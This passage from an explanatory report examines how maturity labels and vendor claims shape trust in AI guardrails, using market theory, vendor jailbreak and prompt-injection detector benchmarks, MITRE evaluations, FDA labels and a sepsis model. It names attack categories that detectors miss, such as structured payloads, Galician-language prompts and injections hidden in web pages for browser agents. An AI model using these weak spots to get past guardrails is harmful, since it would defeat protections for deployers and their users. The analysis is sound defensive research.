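Using an unfinished component can be reasonable. A third of all Cargo packages used the Rust package syn before it reached version 1.0, and their experience with it was better evidence of its quality than its version number. A deployer who ruled out preview guardrails would have rejected gpt-oss-safeguard in favour of OpenAI's older moderation service, which did worse in independent testing.

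It also matters whether the component replaces something. Suppose a company's existing checks stop 80% of attacks, and a beta filter stops 50% and makes its mistakes independently of those checks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 would get past the existing checks alone, 100 would get past both, and 500 would get past the filter if it replaced the checks. Adding the filter is sensible even though it is mediocre, as long as the false alarms are tolerable and the contract allows it. If the provider then withdraws the beta, the company still has its original checks.

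Developers' experience with ordinary software may make them too relaxed about unfinished guardrails. When Rust removes an unstable feature, code that uses it stops compiling and the developer finds out at once. Li and colleagues calculated that about 90% of the affected package versions would compile again with an older compiler. Under those conditions, adopting an unfinished component and fixing it if it breaks is often reasonable. The same approach is riskier with a guardrail, because missed attacks can go unnoticed.

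## What happens to security claims that buyers cannot check?

A buyer who can't tell a good security product from a bad one has no reason to pay extra for the good one. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's paper on used cars. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied the idea to computer security with an example that appears in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which are good. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, but owners of good cars won't sell at that price. That leaves mostly lemons on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000.

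A guardrail vendor could face the same problem. If it spent a year raising its filter's recall from 50% to 95% but customers couldn't see the difference, it would struggle to charge more than a rival that had spent the year on advertising.

### When the seller doesn't know either

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objected that a buyer's ignorance doesn't prove that the seller knows any better. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it will prevent burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would reveal only what that burglar can do, and real burglars look for whatever gaps the test missed. The company that made the alarm has the same difficulty. Grigg called products sold under these conditions "silver bullets" and set out four kinds of market:

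| | Buyer knows the quality | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary efficient market | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller doesn't know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks) | Silver bullets (security) |

In principle, a buyer could work out what a security product is worth. Suppose an attack would cost *C* and has a probability *p*, and the product cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s*. In Grigg's model, the expected saving is

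saving = *C* × *p* × (*S* + *s* − *S* × *s*).

If a bank has a 5% chance each year of losing $2 million to an attack, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A filter that halves the probability of that loss without changing its size is worth $50,000 a year. But if the bank knows only that the filter cuts the probability by somewhere between 10% and 90%, the filter could be worth anything from $10,000 to $90,000 a year, and the calculation does little to help the bank choose a filter.

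Grigg argued that buyers therefore rely on signals, much as employers who can't observe an applicant's productivity go by university degrees. Buyers also copy each other, because after a breach it is easier to defend buying what everyone else buys than choosing something unusual, even if the unusual product was better. The evidence in Grigg's essay is mostly anecdotal. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey suggests that buyers know little, but it doesn't show how much sellers know.

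Both models partly describe the market for guardrails. Guardrails are easier to test than burglar alarms, because anyone with access can send one a thousand known attacks and count the misses. Vendors routinely run such tests and most customers don't, so for known attacks the market resembles Akerlof's. Neither side knows how well a guardrail will hold up against attackers who study it and adapt, which is closer to Grigg's account. The bank may be better able than the vendor to judge false alarms, since it has its own customers' messages and the vendor usually doesn't.

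A bank that pays for the test can also learn more before buying than Akerlof's car buyer could. But it may not be able to share the results. AWS, for example, keeps customers' beta results confidential. Each customer then has to repeat the test or trust the vendor's figures.

### Guardrail vendors' own benchmarks

Guardrails AI sells guardrails, and its *AI Guardrails Index* ranks its own product first in a comparison of jailbreak detectors. Its detector scores 0.8118, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a general-purpose language model, scores 0.8101. The company calls its detector the "top performer of all guardrails tested", but a gap that small could easily disappear with a different set of prompts. The speed difference is more convincing, since the detector was about 35 times as fast as Haiku.

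Guardrails AI chose the data and disclosed what the data contained. Of the 2,950 attack samples, about 46% involved role-play or pretending, and only 22 hid the attack inside a program for the model to run. A bank worried about role-play attacks would learn something from the index, but one whose chatbot handles code would learn very little. That bank could download the dataset and add its own samples.

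The security company NeuralTrust disclosed more about its four guardrail models. It tested its jailbreak and toxicity detectors on a benchmark it had built itself. It tested the other two, which detect prompt injection in outside content and sort prompts by topic, on examples set aside from their training data. Those models never trained on the test examples, so they could not have memorised the answers. But the examples came from the same sources as the training data, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar attacks.

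The injection detector caught 99.8% of attacks in this test, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About 94% of the attacks came from two sources, and it caught nearly all of those. It caught only 43 (81.1%) of the 53 attacks hidden in pages for browser agents. A deployer building a browser agent should give more weight to the 81.1% figure, although it comes from a small sample.

NeuralTrust also compared its jailbreak detector with Amazon's and Microsoft's, and acknowledged that it had a "home-field advantage" because it designed the benchmark around its own categories. It advertises an 18-point lead over Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails "at matched false-positive rates", but the rates in its results don't match. NeuralTrust's detector caught 92.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless prompts. At its most sensitive setting, Bedrock caught 74.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.0% of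 harmless prompts.

At those rates, NeuralTrust would catch 92 of the 100 attacks in the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations and raise about 2,300 false alarms. Bedrock would catch 74 attacks and raise fewer than 50 false alarms. The bank might still prefer NeuralTrust if a missed attack were very expensive, but it would have to handle more than 2,200 extra false alarms to catch 18 more attacks.

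The scores vendors give rival products also depend on who designed the test. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a jailbreak detector, scored 0.73 in Guardrails AI's index but had an F1 score of only 0.50 in NeuralTrust's comparison. The measures and versions may differ, so the gap doesn't show that either vendor miscalculated.

Vendors' benchmarks are probably more useful for finding a product's weaknesses than for choosing the best product, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. NeuralTrust reported that its jailbreak detector caught only 75% of "structured payloads" (fragmentary attacks laid out like templates) and only 85% of attacks in Galician. A bank could begin its own testing with these two kinds of attack.

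### An evaluation with no ranking and several perfect scores

An independent test doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because vendors still decide how to advertise the results. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, evaluates products that detect and block intruders on company networks. Like buyers of guardrails, buyers of these products have trouble checking what they do. MITRE's testers imitate particular hacking groups and record how each product responds. MITRE (2025) published its latest results on 10 December 2025 and reminded readers that the evaluations "do not rank vendors".

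On the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) announced "flawless" results, with 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives. Sophos advertised 100% detection and noted in a footnote that this came from the "Configuration Change" run, apparently after it had adjusted its settings. ESET reported that it had tied for first place with 100% protection, but it also disclosed its detection score of 66.67% and explained that it tries to keep the number of alerts low.

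Cybereason claimed perfect scores in detection and protection with no false positives. But according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked harmless activity in a test designed to catch false positives. Cybereason may have counted only false alarms in the detection tests, but a buyer couldn't tell that from the headline.

A company could also make the same products look bad. VectorCertain, which was promoting a rival product, said in a press release that the best vendors had blocked only 31% of attackers' actions. It said the best result in the cloud test was one step blocked out of thirteen. If blocking that step ended the attack, a vendor could call the result 100% protection while VectorCertain called it 7.7%. VectorCertain also said that every vendor scored zero against identity attacks, but it appears to have counted a test that, according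 to Forrester, MITRE dropped because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration.

Vendors have also adapted their products to the evaluation. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that some vendors set their products in 2024 to turn all kinds of background noise into alerts. That raised their detection scores but would have produced more alerts than real security staff could handle. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Forrester analyst Allie Mellen, who warned after the 2025 round that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only part of its results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

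Meanwhile, the number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Palo Alto Networks (2025) used its withdrawal notice to mention its 100% results from the previous two rounds.

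MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave other reasons in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025): taking part required a lot of staff time, MITRE may have made the test too hard, and a yearly forum for planning it with vendors had lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" three months before the company advertised its flawless results.

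The departures make the remaining scores harder to interpret. Techzine reports that two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, while the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Some products may have improved, but the weaker participants had also dropped out. A buyer who saw only the 2025 results could easily conclude that nearly all such products detect almost every attack step.

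MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026, and at least one vendor, Field Effect, has announced it will take part in the 2026 round. Other vendors have joined PIVOT, a new test run by the British company SE Labs. Poireault lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among them. SE Labs does not tell vendors when attacks will come and forbids artificial configurations, which should make it harder to tune a product for the test. It plans to let analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before it publishes the results in January 2027.

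### Why vendors advertise one number

Buyers ask for simple answers. Forrester found that many security staff struggle to interpret MITRE's results, partly because there is so much data and partly because MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. A vendor that lists the conditions under which its product works has to compete with vendors that claim "100%".

Detailed figures also go out of date. Clancy warned against comparing MITRE's results from year to year because each round imitates different attackers. NeuralTrust retrains its models on examples based on the mistakes they make in use, so its July 2026 figures may already describe an older version. This is a good reason to date results and name the version tested, but a weak reason to withhold them.

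The strongest reason for secrecy is that disclosure can help attackers, which is why OpenAI said it published only a summary of its Astra report. A bank can use NeuralTrust's breakdown to decide where to test, but an attacker can also learn from it to try structured payloads. However, an attacker who can use the product can often find its weak spots by trial and error. Grigg thought secrecy did more harm than good, because it kept companies from learning from each other's breaches and left them copying the same defences.

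### A badge that bad websites wanted more

Buyers who can't judge products themselves may look for a badge from someone who can. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether this worked for websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal and relied largely on the sites' own statements about themselves. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for emails and downloaded programs to find spam and spyware.

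| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites carried the TRUSTe seal more often, at 0.38% compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites. This is probably because untrustworthy sites gained more from looking safe and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

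The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The share of untrustworthy sites on TRUSTe's list also seems to have risen as the list grew, from none of 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification. It could also have pointed out that its rules covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, so a site could obey the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answered that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

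BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and had a better record, but with only 287 sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. Its checks were slow, few sites joined, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

A guardrail provider can call its product "production ready" without paying a fee or passing even TRUSTe's checks. A provider with a weak product can therefore use the label easily, but that doesn't show that weak products carry it more often. Testing this would require a comparison like Edelman's, and the independent guardrail benchmarks so far don't sort products by label.

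### When a regulator checks the claim

Regulators can demand evidence that buyers never saw, but usually only after customers have relied on the claim. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about AI-powered scanners it had sold to more than 800 schools. According to the complaint, Evolv had said the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

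The scanners had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly failed to detect. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A developer who lowers a jailbreak detector's threshold also accepts more false alarms to catch more threats, but the school officials learned how large that tradeoff was only after the stabbing.

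The product's name was part of the problem. Evolv insisted that it sold a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. In a passage of its complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, false alarm rates or test results, and would require it to let certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. One commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. That right doesn't cover the hospitals and stadiums that also use the scanners, so a business that bought an AI guardrail because of a false claim could not count on a similar remedy.

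A week later, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. According to *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, by the law firm Akin Gump, the company allegedly claimed without evidence that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates available, and also said that it had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision agreed to a consent order.

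Both cases involved claims that a test could contradict. Enforcement, like the fines under California's frontier AI law, could therefore push cautious vendors towards vaguer wording unless their customers insist on figures. Evolv did give its customers more useful information in 2023, when it introduced a setting meant to detect more knives. It told them the scanners would still miss some knives, false alarms would increase, and schools might need more staff to run the machines.

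## How do doctors and patients read the official status of drugs and devices?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written criteria for calling a product "cleared", "approved" or "breakthrough", so researchers can test whether doctors and patients understand these words correctly. That would be harder with "beta", which each software company defines for itself. Medicine is a fairly favourable test of whether people understand labels, because the words have fixed meanings and many readers are trained professionals.

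### Four official statuses

| Status | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Investigational | Drugs and devices still under study | Researchers may use the product in studies |
| Cleared | Mostly devices of low or moderate risk | The FDA found the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
| Approved | Drugs and the riskiest devices | The FDA concluded that the benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use |
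| Breakthrough | Drugs and devices for serious conditions | For drugs, early evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments, so the FDA speeds up development and review |

"Investigational" is the official status closest to "experimental". Federal regulations require an investigational device to carry a caution that the law limits it to investigational use, and they prohibit its label from presenting it as safe or effective for the purpose under study. Comet could describe its AI guardrails as both "beta" and production-ready, but a device maker that described an investigational device in a similar way would probably break these rules.

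Clearance depends on a comparison with an older device, through a process called 510(k). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that creates an impression of official approval is misbranding its product. A company also misbrands its product if it implies that registering with the FDA means approval, under *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*.

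*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that of 691 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, 97% were cleared through 510(k) and only three went through premarket approval, the stricter process. Even specialists mix up "clearance" and "approval". Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed FDA clearances of AI devices for radiology in a paper titled *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*.

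A company can win approval for a drug by showing that it works better than a placebo, without comparing it with existing treatments. The breakthrough designation, introduced in 2012, requires less evidence. A company can earn it with early results on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of outcomes such as longer life.

### What doctors think the words mean

Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues tested doctors on these definitions in *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (2016). They contacted 1,148 US internists and specialists, and 692 (60%) responded. Of these, 85% knew that approval means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but 73% wrongly thought it also means the drug is as effective as other approved drugs for the same condition.

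Seventy percent of the doctors also thought that the FDA requires a result to be both statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) and clinically important (large enough to matter to patients). Only 6% chose the correct answer, that it strictly requires neither. Random guessing among the four options would have led 25% to choose correctly, so most of the doctors held a mistaken belief rather than simply guessing. The question was somewhat harsh, since a drug company will usually have a statistically significant result even if the rules don't require one.

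To the doctors, the breakthrough designation often implied more evidence than it requires. 52% thought a drug needs strong evidence, such as randomised trials, to receive it, while 45% correctly chose preliminary evidence. About 77% took the word "breakthrough" to mean high-quality evidence that a drug is more effective than existing treatments, but only 26% thought the same about safety. Since 42% said they were not at all familiar with the designation, many were probably relying on the everyday meaning of the word, which suggests that something works well but not that it is safe.

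Richard Pazdur, then a senior FDA official, said in Oncology Times' *Rethinking FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation* that he doubted whether even practising physicians know what all the designations mean. Some patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* took approval to mean that a cancer drug "helps most people" or is better than standard care, while others were more sceptical.

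A deployer who assumes that all "generally available" filters protect about equally well would make the same mistake as the 73%. Waibl and colleagues' tests showed that guardrails differ widely.

### Why 94% chose the "breakthrough" drug

Kesselheim and colleagues also asked the doctors to imagine a patient with a serious condition and two newly approved drugs with similar side effects and insurance coverage. One was described as "an FDA-designated breakthrough drug", and the other as a drug with early promising results that "has not been shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms". The researchers treated the two drugs as identical because both descriptions fit a breakthrough drug, but 94% of the doctors chose the one with the breakthrough label.

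That figure overstates the word's influence, because only the other drug's description mentioned a weakness: no proven effect on survival. A doctor who had never heard of the designation could sensibly have avoided that drug for this reason.

Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues changed this description in a follow-up survey of 2,126 oncologists and primary care doctors, conducted between October 2019 and April 2020 (*Physician Perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, 2022). They described the unlabelled drug as having early promising results which showed that it "may demonstrate substantial improvement over available therapies". This time 59% of the doctors chose the labelled drug, whereas Paquin and colleagues would expect about 50% if the wording made no difference. Doctors still preferred the labelled drug, but most of the earlier preference probably came from the unfavourable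 sentence about the other drug.

The share of doctors who correctly said that the designation requires only preliminary evidence also rose, from 45% to 65%, but this may partly reflect who was asked. Paquin and colleagues asked only doctors who had at least a little familiarity with the term, which left out about 39%, while the earlier survey asked everyone. If the doctors they left out had picked at random among the three answers, about 52% of the whole group would have been right, a rise of seven points instead of 20. The two samples also came from different specialties, and the second came largely from market research panels.

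More than half of the oncologists called themselves familiar or very familiar with the designation, but many misunderstood it. Of those who answered the evidence question, 28% thought the designation required strong evidence. Of the whole sample, 60% wrongly believed that it automatically qualifies a drug for accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a surrogate measure. The FDA had granted accelerated approval for 52 of the 157 breakthrough uses it had approved by the end of 2023, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*.

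Pharmacists knew more than the doctors in the first survey but chose in much the same way. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022) put the original questions to 226 pharmacists in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*. About 67% knew that preliminary evidence is enough for breakthrough status, but 88.5% chose the breakthrough drug over the one described as unproven. Better knowledge of the rules evidently didn't remove the effect of the two descriptions, though fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted took part, so the sample may not be typical.

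This could hurt guardrail providers that publish their failure rates. A deployer comparing Anthropic's published failure rate for its browser agent's safeguards with a rival's "production ready" label might choose the rival simply because it had disclosed no weakness. The product with better evidence would then be underused.

### One word in a drug announcement

Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the word "breakthrough" more cleanly in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). They recruited 597 Americans online and randomly gave each person one of five descriptions of a new lung cancer drug. According to Doyle, in *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*, the facts included that about half of patients' tumours shrank and that the effect lasted seven months. The trial's registration by Dartmouth Health, *FDA "Breakthrough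 Drugs*, and The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs* set out the five versions:

1. The facts alone, including the criteria for the designation but not the word "breakthrough".
2. The facts with the word "promising".
3. The facts with the word "breakthrough".
4. The third version plus an explanation that the FDA had approved the drug because of tumour shrinkage, that nobody had established an improvement in survival or symptoms, and that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials.
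5. The fourth version with "is contingent" in place of "may be contingent".

The drug was rated very or completely effective by 11% of people who read the facts alone, 23% of those who also saw the word "breakthrough", and 25% of those who saw "promising" instead. Either word also made people more likely to call the evidence strong or extremely strong. The share who did so was 43% with the facts alone, 59% with "breakthrough", and 63% with "promising". "Promising" has no legal definition, but it had at least as much effect as the official term "breakthrough".

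The explanations reduced a more specific error, the belief that the drug was proven to save lives. Of those who read the "breakthrough" version, 31% believed this, compared with 16% of those who read the "may be contingent" explanation and 10% of those who read the "is contingent" one. The firmer wording may have helped, but with roughly 120 people in each group, the gap between 16% and 10% could be due to chance.

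The FDA told reporters that its announcements are factual and non-promotional, and that it uses "breakthrough" only for drugs with the designation, according to Fierce Pharma. Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg argued in an editorial published with the trial that Congress and the FDA should stop adopting such terms. Krishnamurti pointed out to Doyle that the FDA must use the official name but can drop "promising".

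High expectations would be less of a problem if breakthrough drugs worked better than others, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Special FDA designations for drug development* describes an analysis of nine cancer drugs that found a high benefit, one of 58 drugs that found no significant difference in tumour response or in how long patients lived without their disease worsening, and a third whose result depended on how benefit was scored. Offord's *Questions Raised About "Breakthrough" Therapies' Clinical Support* reports that the FDA approved these drugs on weaker trial evidence than other drugs. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* notes that FDA guidance allows approval of breakthrough devices with "a greater extent of uncertainty" about their benefits and risks.

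### When a warning changes beliefs but not decisions

Kesselheim and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the doctors in their study, using mock FDA press releases about an invented lung cancer drug approved because it shrank tumours. The table gives the share of doctors who agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement, calculated from the published counts.

| Press release | The drug improves survival | There is strong evidence of benefit | I would suggest it to patients with late-stage lung cancer |
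|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 64% | 61% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" | 63% | 59% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" and the speed of the review | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| With "breakthrough" and a warning that the effect on survival was unknown | 50% | 48% | 89% |

The word "breakthrough" made almost no difference to the doctors. They may pay less attention to a single word when they have the facts. However, each group had only about 150 to 180 doctors, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The doctors also started with more confidence than the public, since 61% saw strong evidence in the facts alone. Most believed the drug improved survival, though they had read only that it shrank tumours.

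The warning lowered both beliefs by 13 or 14 points, but half of the doctors who read it still thought the drug improved survival. The warning hardly changed what they would do. That may have been reasonable, because patients with late-stage lung cancer often have few other options and may accept an uncertain drug. This difference between the warning's effects on beliefs and on intended actions fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

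Members of the public reacted more strongly in another survey experiment. Cherla found that telling people a drug's approval rested on an unvalidated surrogate measure changed their decisions by 14.6 percentage points, and telling them the size of the benefit was uncertain changed their decisions by 12 points.

*Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* found that fewer than half of doctors reported telling patients when a drug's approval depended on a surrogate measure, and at least a third didn't consider this relevant. US law nevertheless relies on doctors to pass on warnings. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a drug company can meet its duty to warn consumers by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. In *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*, Deak argues that gaps in doctors' knowledge weaken this arrangement.

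A deployer is in a similar position between a guardrail's provider and the chatbot's users. If UiPath warns a bank that a filter is a preview, the bank's customers will probably never know, and they depend on the bank to understand the warning.

### AI devices whose advertising goes beyond their clearance

Companies can also add their own claims to an official status. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 medical devices with the public summaries of their 510(k) clearances. The devices all had substantial software, and the FDA had cleared them between November 2021 and March 2022.

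For 96 of the devices (81%), the advertising and the summary agreed about whether the device used AI. Another 15 (13%) were "discrepant", meaning that their makers advertised AI or used related terms such as "predictive analytics", but the summary did not mention AI and the FDA's list of AI devices did not include them. The remaining eight (7%) were "contentious", because their makers only hinted at AI in advertising, with words such as "smart".

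For 52 of the 119 devices, neither the advertising nor the clearance summary mentioned AI. Of the 59 whose advertising made an open claim that fell under the researchers' definition of AI, 15 (about one in four) had no matching statement in the clearance summary. One was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system for measuring blood flow in the brain. Its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI", but the summary referred to an algorithm without discussing AI.

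The comparison by Clark and colleagues shows how a buyer could think the FDA has endorsed something that the public record doesn't mention. A discrepancy doesn't show that a device is unsafe or that the FDA never examined its software. The summaries have no uniform format, and a company may have left out a detail that it gave to the FDA. Clark and colleagues also didn't check claims about accuracy.

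Even when the documents agree, clearance is weak evidence that a device improves patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, with the result in its title. The researchers used an automated search to find published studies and links in FDA summaries to find registered trials, so they may have missed some. Still, a hospital would rarely find evidence about patient outcomes, and not just about the software's readings.

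### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted before outside testing

Hospitals that buy prediction software are in a similar position to organizations that deploy AI guardrails, because they install a supplier's model and run it on every patient. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

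In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63.

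Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so an alert raised the estimated chance of sepsis only from 7%, the rate across all stays, to 12%. The model identified only 183 sepsis cases that the staff had not treated with antibiotics in time.

The two AUC figures differ largely because Epic and the researchers identified and dated sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, which gives the doctors little help. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less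 to hospitals and patients. Buyers needed to know how Epic ran its test to interpret the result, as they do with the accuracy figures for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Michigan's result didn't apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so some hospitals may have got about the performance Epic described.

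Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and this time testing supported the company's accuracy figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site. But when it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct.

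The score threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. A developer who copies the 0.7 threshold from OpenAI's sample configuration takes the same kind of risk.

More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have found in tests that it worked well enough for their patients, but many hospitals don't run such tests. Of US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check the models' accuracy locally and 44% check them for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Well-resourced hospitals run these checks more often than rural ones and those serving poorer areas.

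### Health claims on dietary supplements

Dietary supplements are a closer match for AI guardrails, because sellers can make many claims about them that no regulator has checked. US sellers can advertise that a supplement "supports heart health" if the label carries a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease. Legally, the phrase refers to the normal working of the body, not protection from heart attacks.

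Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, tested whether readers see that difference. They showed 2,239 US adults one of four labels for fish oil and asked how likely it was to prevent various diseases:

| Label on the fish oil | Thought it likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|
| No health claim | 53.9% |
| "Supports heart health" | 62.5% |
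| "May reduce risk of coronary heart disease", with a qualification on the back | 60.3% |

The fourth label, "supports cognitive function", made people more likely to expect fish oil to protect against dementia. The third label said in smaller type on the back that the research was supportive but not conclusive, and people who saw it were nearly as optimistic as those who saw the plain "heart health" claim. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements do not prevent heart attacks and similar events, but many people in the label study already believed in the benefit before they saw any label.

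To remove the effect of earlier beliefs, the researchers showed another 2,164 adults an invented supplement called Viadin H. About 40% of those who saw a heart-related claim expected the supplement to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with a little over 20% of those who saw a brain-related claim. Neither claim changed what people expected about cancer or osteoporosis, so readers extended the claim from "heart health" to heart disease but not to health in general.

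Assadourian and colleagues varied the claims but not the "not evaluated" disclaimer, so their results can't show whether people understand it. Other disclaimers grade the science behind a health claim, and most US consumers take these as a sign of the product's quality rather than the strength of the evidence, according to research reviewed in *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products*. A deployer could similarly misread "preview" as a judgement on the filter when it is a statement about the provider's commitments.

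### From doctors to software deployers

The medical experiments apply most directly to claims such as "production ready", which sound like praise, as "breakthrough" does. They suggest that such a phrase would impress a deployer who had little other information, and matter less to one who had test results. They don't show that "beta", which sounds like a caution, would lower expectations by a similar amount. The warnings that worked in these experiments specified what was unknown, such as whether the drug helped patients live longer, whereas "beta" doesn't tell the reader what is unfinished. Proposals for standard fact sheets on AI models are based on the same finding.

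Doctors can look up the FDA's definitions, but deployers of AI safeguards have no shared definitions for maturity labels. Since many doctors misread the FDA's terms anyway, clearer definitions alone would probably not prevent deployers from misreading labels. But the doctors were answering survey questions about imaginary drugs, with no time to look anything up. A bank's engineers can also read the documentation and test a filter before deciding whether to use it, while a doctor can't run a trial before writing a prescription.

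Once the software is running, hospitals can check what it missed more easily than the bank can. A patient whose sepsis the model missed usually becomes visibly ill, so the Michigan researchers could count the missed cases from the records. The bank has no comparable record of the attacks its filter missed.

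## Does overreliance follow from a misread label?

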